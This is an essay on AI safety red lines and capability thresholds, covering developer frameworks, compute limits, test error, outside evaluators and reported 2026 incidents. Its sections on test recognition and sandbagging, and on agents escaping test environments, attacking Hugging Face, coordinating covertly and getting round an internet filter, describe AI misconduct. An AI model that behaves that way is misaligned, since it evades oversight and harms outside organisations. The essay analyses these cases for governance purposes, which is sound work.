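Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at the novice threshold but below the expert one. It had put Opus 4 in the same position as a precaution sixteen months earlier, although its models improved enormously in between. Because the scale has only two thresholds, a model can become much more capable without any change in its official status.

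The companies also attach different consequences to reaching the expert threshold. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and would advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it has more to lose than Anthropic from deciding that a model has reached the threshold.

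### Precaution and discretion

A precautionary trigger still has a cut-off, but it applies to the developer's confidence instead of the model's ability. No developer can rule out a danger with certainty. A company that acts on a 5% chance that a model has reached a threshold and one that acts at 30% could reach opposite decisions from the same results, and both could truthfully say they were being cautious. None of the three companies has published the figure it uses.

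The people who judge that confidence mostly work for the developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders weighs test results together with "holistic judgment", and the company's leadership may reject its recommendation. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that August and divided the oversight of biological and other extreme risks among other departments. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It sets alert thresholds to warn that a model is nearing a critical level, but may move a threshold if it judges that a model that has reached it is still far from that level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the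 framework, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The precautionary trigger fixes one problem with a blurred line by allowing safeguards to be added before anyone has proved the danger. In 2025 it led two competitors to add protections within two months of each other, on evidence too weak to satisfy a court. But it doesn't give rivals a line they can see. A competitor can read a published test score, but it can't observe how worried another company's managers are, so it can't tell restraint from complacency.

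A government could remove some of this discretion by specifying how the rule treats uncertainty. It might require safeguards unless a randomised trial shows that even the upper end of the interval for uplift is below 1.5-fold. The trial by Hong and colleagues would then have required safeguards for the models of mid-2025, because its interval reached 2.62, even though the AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome. But harmless models would rarely be exempt. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and a model makes no difference, a trial would need about 660 people in each group to have a 50% chance of showing that uplift is below 1.5-fold. That is more than eight times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had, for eight weeks in a laboratory, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results came out.

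## Can outsiders check whether a line has been crossed?

Supporters of red lines usually promise that outsiders will be able to check them, and the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted this quality more than any other. How well outsiders can check a line depends on what it limits. Inspectors can count the computation that goes into a model, much as they can weigh uranium, but testers have to elicit the model's capabilities because these can't be counted directly.

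### Counting computation

Two American states set compute thresholds at ten times the EU's 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. As in the EU, developers that cross the threshold take on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but face no ban.

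The total number of operations depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they work and how long they run. If each chip completed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, ten thousand chips would reach the EU's figure in about 29 days, and a hundred thousand would reach California's in the same time. The developer knows these figures before it starts, so it can warn a regulator in advance. A regulator who doubts the total can compare it with the company's chip purchases and electricity use.

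Computation is a poor guide to danger, however. Developers keep finding better training methods, so a given ability takes less computation every year. If the amount fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, below all the legal thresholds. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. And a small model trained only on biological data might help a weapon maker more than a far larger chatbot.

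*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) answers part of this objection. It argues that better methods also help the developers with the most chips, so those developers will stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences against weaker models. A treaty would then need to govern only the most advanced models of the day, and would not have to defend fixed capability limits for ever. This is a reasonable defence of compute thresholds, but a capability red line is a fixed limit, so accepting the argument means giving up on holding one.

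California's lawmakers consider computation, but they also require developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes. The law describes the danger well but doesn't state what a model capable of such damage would score on any test.

### Why a failed test proves little

If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so. A failure is inconclusive, because the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. A red line forbids any system that can do a particular thing, so a developer that claims to comply is claiming that no tester, however skilled, could get the system to do it.

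Even the simplest version of this claim takes a lot of testing. Ten failed attempts leave a lot of doubt, as the replication tests showed. To be 95% sure that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the model, tools and network they tested.

Alex Mallen is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), he says it is "very difficult" to make sure that AI test results reveal much outside the settings in which testers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results get less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because there are more sources of variation.

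Two honest testers could also publish quite different numbers for the same model, because the results depend partly on their own choices. When METR (2026) measured how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it warned that the figure depended heavily on judgement calls in its method.

### Disputes near the line

The figures below are hypothetical. Suppose the line is at 50 and the test's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of readings fall within 5 points of the model's true level. The last column shows how often two independent testers would get readings on opposite sides of the line.

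| True level | Chance that a test reads above 50 | Chance that two testers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 40 | 2% | 4% |
| 47 | 27% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 53 | 73% | 40% |
| 60 | 98% | 4% |
| 65 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The test wrongly places a lawful model at 47 above the line 27% of the time, and an unlawful model at 53 below it equally often. It almost never places a model at 35 above the line. The test therefore works well over most of the scale but poorly just below the line, where developers have a reason to keep their models.

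It also matters who reports the result. If a developer is allowed to run the test three times and publish only the lowest score, a model at 53 will be reported as under the line 62% of the time.

Averaging four independent tests halves the random error, so the model at 47 scores above the line only 12% of the time. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that is always in the same direction, such as the one that weak tools produce. If weak tools take 10 points off every reading, a model at 55 will score above the line 16% of the time on a single test. On the average of four it will do so only 2% of the time, so the extra tests make the testers more confident of the wrong answer.

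A regulator could allow for error by acting on any reading above 40. That would flag the model at 53 more than 99% of the time. It would also flag the lawful model at 47 in 92% of tests and the one at 35 in 16%, so developers would face many false accusations, which can end an agreement between rivals who both mean to keep it.

### When a model recognises a test

Some of the error comes from the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models as increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. In a 2025 experiment, the two organisations found that models acted covertly less often when their written reasoning mentioned being tested than when it didn't. Other joint work found that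 models could increasingly put the grader's apparent preferences ahead of the user's instructions as one kind of training continued.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. This is a serious problem for any rule about behaviour. It is less serious for a rule about ability, because testers can tell the model to do its best, and the problem remains only if the model deliberately does badly, which specialists call sandbagging. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* listed both test recognition and gaming among their worries.

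Testers can partly guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, in two ways. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In November 2025 OpenAI reported giving several outside organisations direct access to this text, which let them find cases of sandbagging that might not show anywhere else. Testers can also train a copy of the model further so that it tries as hard as it can at the dangerous task, as OpenAI did before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Outsiders can use either method only if the developer lets them, and the first also depends on the model writing down its real reasons.

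### How the 2026 escapes came to light

Outsiders can more easily tell that a line has been crossed when a system actually does something forbidden, since there is often a victim. In 2026, agents that developers were testing or training reached systems outside their test environments several times.

| What happened | When | First public report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
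| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations | from April | Anthropic, 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent got round an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

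Anthropic's cases took longer to emerge. Anadolu Agency reported that they arose in badly configured evaluations going back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest case and Anthropic's announcement. The September case, reported by Press Trust of India, emerged within five days, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then.

When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number yet.

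Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, got only two days at OpenAI at first, and eventually six, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they had to hand most of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

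When agents have done something, outsiders can look for logs and victims, but an ability that no agent has used leaves neither. If a model could copy itself across the internet but had never tried, outsiders could learn of this only through tests, which would require access to the model.

### What developers let outsiders see

The UK AI Security Institute can publish specific and unflattering results. In September 2026 it reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute has no legal power to demand models, so it relies on developers to share them.

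Private evaluators also get considerable access, but under contracts that can restrict what they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, but they decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

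In September 2026, after the escapes, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same with access like an employee's. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. They wanted at least these conditions:

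- Evaluators are independent of the companies, with no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with them.
- Each company takes in several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to short, narrow redactions.
- Companies can't retaliate, and evaluators can count on their funding even if the results are unflattering.
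- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

The third condition soon caused trouble. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. Both sides have a point, because evaluators often need the details that companies most want to hide, such as how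 a model was trained, to judge the risk.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models work against their developers. They may speak only to staff OpenAI selects, but they can publicly explain what limited their work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study what goes on inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

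NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called these terms much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that they can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that none of them will check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which seems to conflict with the signatories' first condition.

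Another gap in the pilot, for anyone who wants to enforce a red line, is that none of the four evaluators is assigned to test whether a model can replicate itself or help make a weapon. All four will study how models tend to behave and whether OpenAI would notice if they misbehaved. The pilot comes closest to checking the Beijing scientists' line on deception, since Apollo will test whether a model could hide its intentions.

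### What an international inspector would need

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of hacking. According to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of serious incidents. The scientists also want developers to initially keep the most advanced models off outside networks. An inspector could check this fairly easily, because a computer is either connected to the internet or it isn't. But the body they describe would police containment and have no means of telling whether a model had crossed a capability line.

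Not everyone sees a need for it. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign and has blamed the incidents mainly on poor engineering.

A body that enforced limits on training would have to know where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant devices that can prove what a chip has computed. The body would keep a registry of chips, data centres and chip factories, and carry out random inspections of all three. Aarne and Petrie think a first census of chips would be relatively easy because a few multinational companies own most of them. National intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, as they have done for nuclear inspectors.

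Inspectors would check only a sample of the devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors thoroughly examine one new device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one that has been tampered with when there are 1,000 such devices. By the same formula, the chance is over 99% for 5,000 devices and 0.1% for a single one. Sampling would therefore work much better against secret training runs, which need a great many chips, than against theft, where one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

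American export controls give some idea of how such a system would work. After the United States tightened its definition of restricted AI chips in October 2023, companies could no longer get round the rule legally, and smuggling became widespread instead. Aarne and Petrie count this as evidence that officials can write a workable technical definition. They expect any undeclared computing to be small, but accept that it would be difficult to prove that no government has a secret data centre, since governments can press companies to falsify records.

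To judge what a model can do, the body would also need the model itself, with its filters off and its chain of thought visible, and enough time to test it properly. Developers guard their models very closely, and a foreign government that obtained one would gain any forbidden capability it had.

The body would also need the consent of the states where the developers are based. In the autumn of 2026 Washington asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that the Trump administration had reversed the request by 11 October. LBC reported that the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister,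 Kanishka Narayan. Britain is among America's closest allies and has tested American models for years, yet it lost access because of a request. An inspectorate that included China would need a treaty that American officials could not set aside so easily.

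## What did developers do when they reached their own lines?

Developers can test their own models without a treaty or anyone's permission. They also wrote the thresholds in their safety frameworks, so they could choose lines they thought they could accept. If fixed lines were going to hold anywhere in AI, they should have held in these frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced moments when their published policies called for them to slow down.

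### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

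OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because the model might attack the company's own systems.

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is weaker than it sounds, because the halt ends once the company has "specified" protection that would meet a Critical standard, although a separate rule says the protection must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not worked out the Critical standard when it made the promise. The company expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

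### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Developers had already used the same kind of precautionary trigger for biological weapons risks.

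Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training met the new security rules and could continue, but a significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. The new protections included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated took about 20% as much computing power as running the model being monitored.

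On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

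This is strong evidence, but OpenAI still had to judge whether these results amounted to "many" hardened critical systems.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities, and a programme for people who defend computer systems was to come later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

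### How much of this the line caused

OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, which did not involve Astra. The table lists the reasons it gave for slowing down or starting again.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | stopped research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools | the Hugging Face attack |
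| 7 August | paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | could not rule out Critical |
| August | stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run | the attack, and the evidence about Astra |
| 28 August | restarted the largest run | new safety and security requirements in place |
| 20 September | stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | an agent had got round an internet filter |

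The Critical threshold alone accounts for the August 7 pause, the extra monitoring of Astra and the limits on who could use its hacking skills. It also led OpenAI to tell the public about a dangerous ability nearly four weeks before release. The attack might have caused the two-week pause even without the threshold.

The September stop was the broadest and lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was caused by an escape rather than a test score. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model that attacked Hugging Face had not been placed at Critical, so a rule that took effect only at that level would not have prevented the attack.

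OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. As worded, the duty to halt applied only once a model had reached Critical, and by the time OpenAI found that Astra had, it considered its safeguards sufficient. A company could avoid the duty by delaying that finding until its safeguards were ready. In August OpenAI did nearly the opposite by acting before it was sure, but the wording would still allow another company, or a later management, to wait.

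The rule also assumes that testers will notice when a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI found the evidence in Astra after a few days of evaluation, and nobody outside the company knows how much earlier in training the ability appeared.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

A company that reaches a capability threshold may proceed if its safeguards are adequate, so the most important decision in the Astra case was about safeguards, where the evidence is weaker. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore still got past the model's own refusals. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request through. Other filters and account monitoring would then have to catch it.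 OpenAI did not publish how low the success rate of attacks must be for the risk to be small enough.

OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the traps in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations, however, Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than Sol. Both results could be correct, since the simulations differed, but outsiders have conflicting evidence on whether Astra respects limits. OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

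### What OpenAI's framework requires now

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that models were reaching thresholds it had mostly drawn up in 2023. At the end of November, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest published. OpenAI had therefore released its first Critical model under a framework it had meant to update beforehand.

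In the meantime, OpenAI described new practices in blog posts. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model, even if the model has crossed no threshold. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices, so the duty to halt at Critical might be kept, changed or dropped.

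### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a broader promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If its models' abilities outran the required safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. Other developers made similar promises. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 policies it examined.

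Anthropic had the required safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so it did not need to pause. The threshold for automating AI research was harder to apply. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer show it was below the threshold.

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether better tools could make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. That left none of the 16 who thought the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and Anthropic relied mainly on this result to conclude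 that the model was below it.

The five may have misunderstood the question. But Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who gave the more convenient answer, and some of them might also have changed their minds if asked again. Anthropic expected such assessments to become substantially more ambiguous.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Later that month Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the 2023 pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

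One of Anthropic's reasons was the ambiguity of its capability levels, which supports critics who say that lines on a gradual scale are hard to apply. But ambiguity doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, because the company already had a precautionary trigger for ambiguous cases and could have kept both.

Competition explains the change better. In a passage quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" because catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. If it paused alone and its customers moved to a rival with weaker safeguards, the overall risk could go up. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors. The new condition also requires a pause only when a company has a comfortable lead, which is when pausing is easiest. It lifts the obligation in a close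 race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is "significant", which adds another vague threshold to the ones it had found ambiguous.

Anthropic did not publicly invoke the pledge before dropping it, so nobody knows whether the company would have stopped. Without outside enforcement, a developer can drop a promise before it has been tested.

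Anthropic kept some capability thresholds and has since changed them, including by rewording its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. It has also slowed down voluntarily. InfoCom, a Greek news site citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its new leading models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident. A company can therefore slow down without a published line, but outsiders then cannot predict when it will do so again, or object if it doesn't.

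### When companies redraw their own lines

David Manheim expected lines like these to give way. In early 2026, months before the Astra case, he argued that companies repeatedly release a new ability before people debate whether it crosses the line. For example, early proposals treated letting AI act independently online as plainly off limits. Companies now sell agents that do this, and the debate has shifted to permissions and monitoring. Some products let users turn off the prompts that ask for their approval.

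Manheim thinks ignored lines do harm because each one makes the next easier to ignore. He fears that if an AI-enabled chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would see it as one more crossed line instead of an obvious emergency. He concludes that people should either enforce lines politically or stop drawing them. At a minimum, he wants governments to be able to monitor AI systems and shut them down.

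Karl von Wendt, whose earlier list of red lines Manheim had used as an example, disagreed. He accepted that a line nobody respects is useless, but argued that ignoring or redrawing one is a signal. He said that people don't decide criminal law is pointless because someone commits murder, and that past failures to agree on AI lines are a reason to work harder on them. He also wanted rules for what developers decide, such as how much computation to use and which safety tests to run, because a developer can break such a rule before anyone gets hurt.

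OpenAI's record partly supports Manheim. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) notes that the company once said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The 2025 framework abolished the medium level and lets OpenAI release High and Critical models if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old ratings already took safeguards into account. But OpenAI replaced a stated maximum with a judgement that is harder for outsiders to check.

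The Astra case fits his account less well. Because of its threshold, OpenAI disclosed a dangerous ability before releasing the model, delayed parts of its work and restricted access. These steps were burdensome, and a company whose thresholds were only for show would not have taken them. However, OpenAI had safeguards it considered adequate within weeks, so its response is weak evidence that a company would hold to a line that required it to stop for a year or abandon a model.

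Anthropic's change supports both Manheim and von Wendt. The company redrew its line, as Manheim would predict. Journalists could report the change only because Anthropic had published its original promise, which is von Wendt's point. But no regulator could hold the company to that promise.

### Three companies without a common line

Each company's line applied only to that company. OpenAI's framework would not have made a rival pause if the rival had built a model as good at hacking as Astra. OpenAI says the framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so the law did not impose the same steps on everyone either.

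*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, sets out how far apart the companies were. One of its authors works at CeSIA, which helped to run the Global Call. It compares these cyber thresholds, using Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025:

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and using important flaws | not stated |
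| OpenAI, Critical | the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | not stated |
| Google DeepMind | the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | no generative AI |
| Anthropic | no threshold | not applicable |

Anthropic's earlier policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold and safeguards for later. Version 3.0 dropped the category without setting either, though the company still tests its models for cyberattack ability. Anthropic was therefore the only company without a cyber line, and its Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest of the three models in the network attack test described earlier.

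OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so the paper considers a common standard feasible there. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at either of the other two companies, and the paper concludes that the companies can't currently agree on a common line at that level. A competitor that wanted to match OpenAI's restraint over Astra would have had no equivalent threshold in its own rules.

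Even the two similar thresholds can give different results for the same model, because OpenAI's depends on ability and Google DeepMind's on expected harm. The paper calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success causes $5 million in damage, for a total of $500 million. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $500 million if anyone can use it, but only $50 million if the developer limits it to vetted users and this cuts the added harm to a tenth. With a $100 million limit on added harm, only the unrestricted release would exceed the threshold. OpenAI's threshold would give the same result for both releases, because the model's ability is the same.

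Expected harm is also very hard to estimate. The paper uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The paper describes its figures for attacks and success rates as illustrative, and it found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

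Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI raised a similar concern on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wrote that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". It asked for shared capability thresholds that developers could pass only by showing that they had sufficient safeguards.

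## Would a different kind of trigger work better than a fixed line?

Anthropic found its fixed capability levels hard to apply, and OpenAI stopped work at a threshold that its rivals did not share. A different kind of trigger might avoid these problems. To do the job of a red line between rivals, it would need four qualities:

- People can state it in a sentence, so that each side knows what the others have in mind.
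- A rival can check it.
- It stays relevant as AI improves.
- Its supporters can explain why the limit is where it is, because an unexplained number is easy to renegotiate.

### A limit on speed

Governments could limit how fast AI improves instead of what it can do. This seems to suit recursive self-improvement, where the worry is that AI research will speed up until people can no longer oversee it.

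OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's Critical threshold, the one Segerie cited, is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 taking only four weeks. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also meet the threshold, whatever the pace. A lower threshold, High, applies when a model helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. High requires only stronger security, while Critical brings the same duty to halt development as OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

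Anthropic uses a multiple of two instead of five. It would consider its threshold met if it saw or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase. It bases the normal rate on the progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

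Anthropic explains "twice the rate" with an example. If a company triples its computing power and makes its training methods three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined effect is a ninefold increase. Two normal years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and a company that doubles its rate of progress achieves that in one year. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's multiple of five would mean an increase of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, in a year.

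Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the rate of progress. If it doubled the pace at which methods improve, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year, but computing power would still triple. The combined increase would be 27-fold instead of the usual ninefold. Because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, progress would be one and a half times as fast. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either kind of doubling. Anthropic clarified the wording about five weeks later.

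A threshold on speed is still a fixed cut-off. Anthropic's line is twice the normal rate, so a company at 1.9 times is below it and one at 2.1 times is above it. Nobody has shown that the danger begins at two times the normal rate, or at five.

A speed threshold can also take effect too late. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a forum post, makes this criticism of OpenAI. Taking "several months" to mean six, the post estimates that AI would make about three years' worth of progress before the threshold applied. Six months at five times the normal pace would produce two and a half years' worth, and speeding up to that pace would add more. Anthropic's rule has less of this problem because the company can act on an acceleration that it expects.

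Measuring speed takes time too. Suppose models normally gain 15 points a year on some index, and testers can't be sure of an acceleration until models are 10 points ahead of the old trend. That takes eight months at twice the normal pace and two months at five times. Models gain the same 10 extra points in both cases, so a lower multiple doesn't let testers detect the acceleration after fewer extra points. If a rule waits until the sixth month at five times the normal pace, models get 30 points ahead, which is two years of normal progress.

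Real measurements are probably worse than this. The critic cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly training methods become more efficient, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that is the time efficiency takes to double, a developer could go from doubling it every 12 months to every six and still be within the interval. The critic adds that recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

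Rivals would find it harder still, because they see only what a company releases. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that 17 of 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems that are best at research for internal use. Outside evaluators haven't supplied the missing information. According to the critic, self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluator. Judging by the tasks ITPro listed, none of the four evaluators that OpenAI let in that November will measure the pace of research either.

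Even an evaluator with full access would have to decide whether AI had caused the speed-up. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could credit new chips or new staff. Anthropic's wording makes this harder, since automation only has to be a plausible cause, but Anthropic decides what is plausible.

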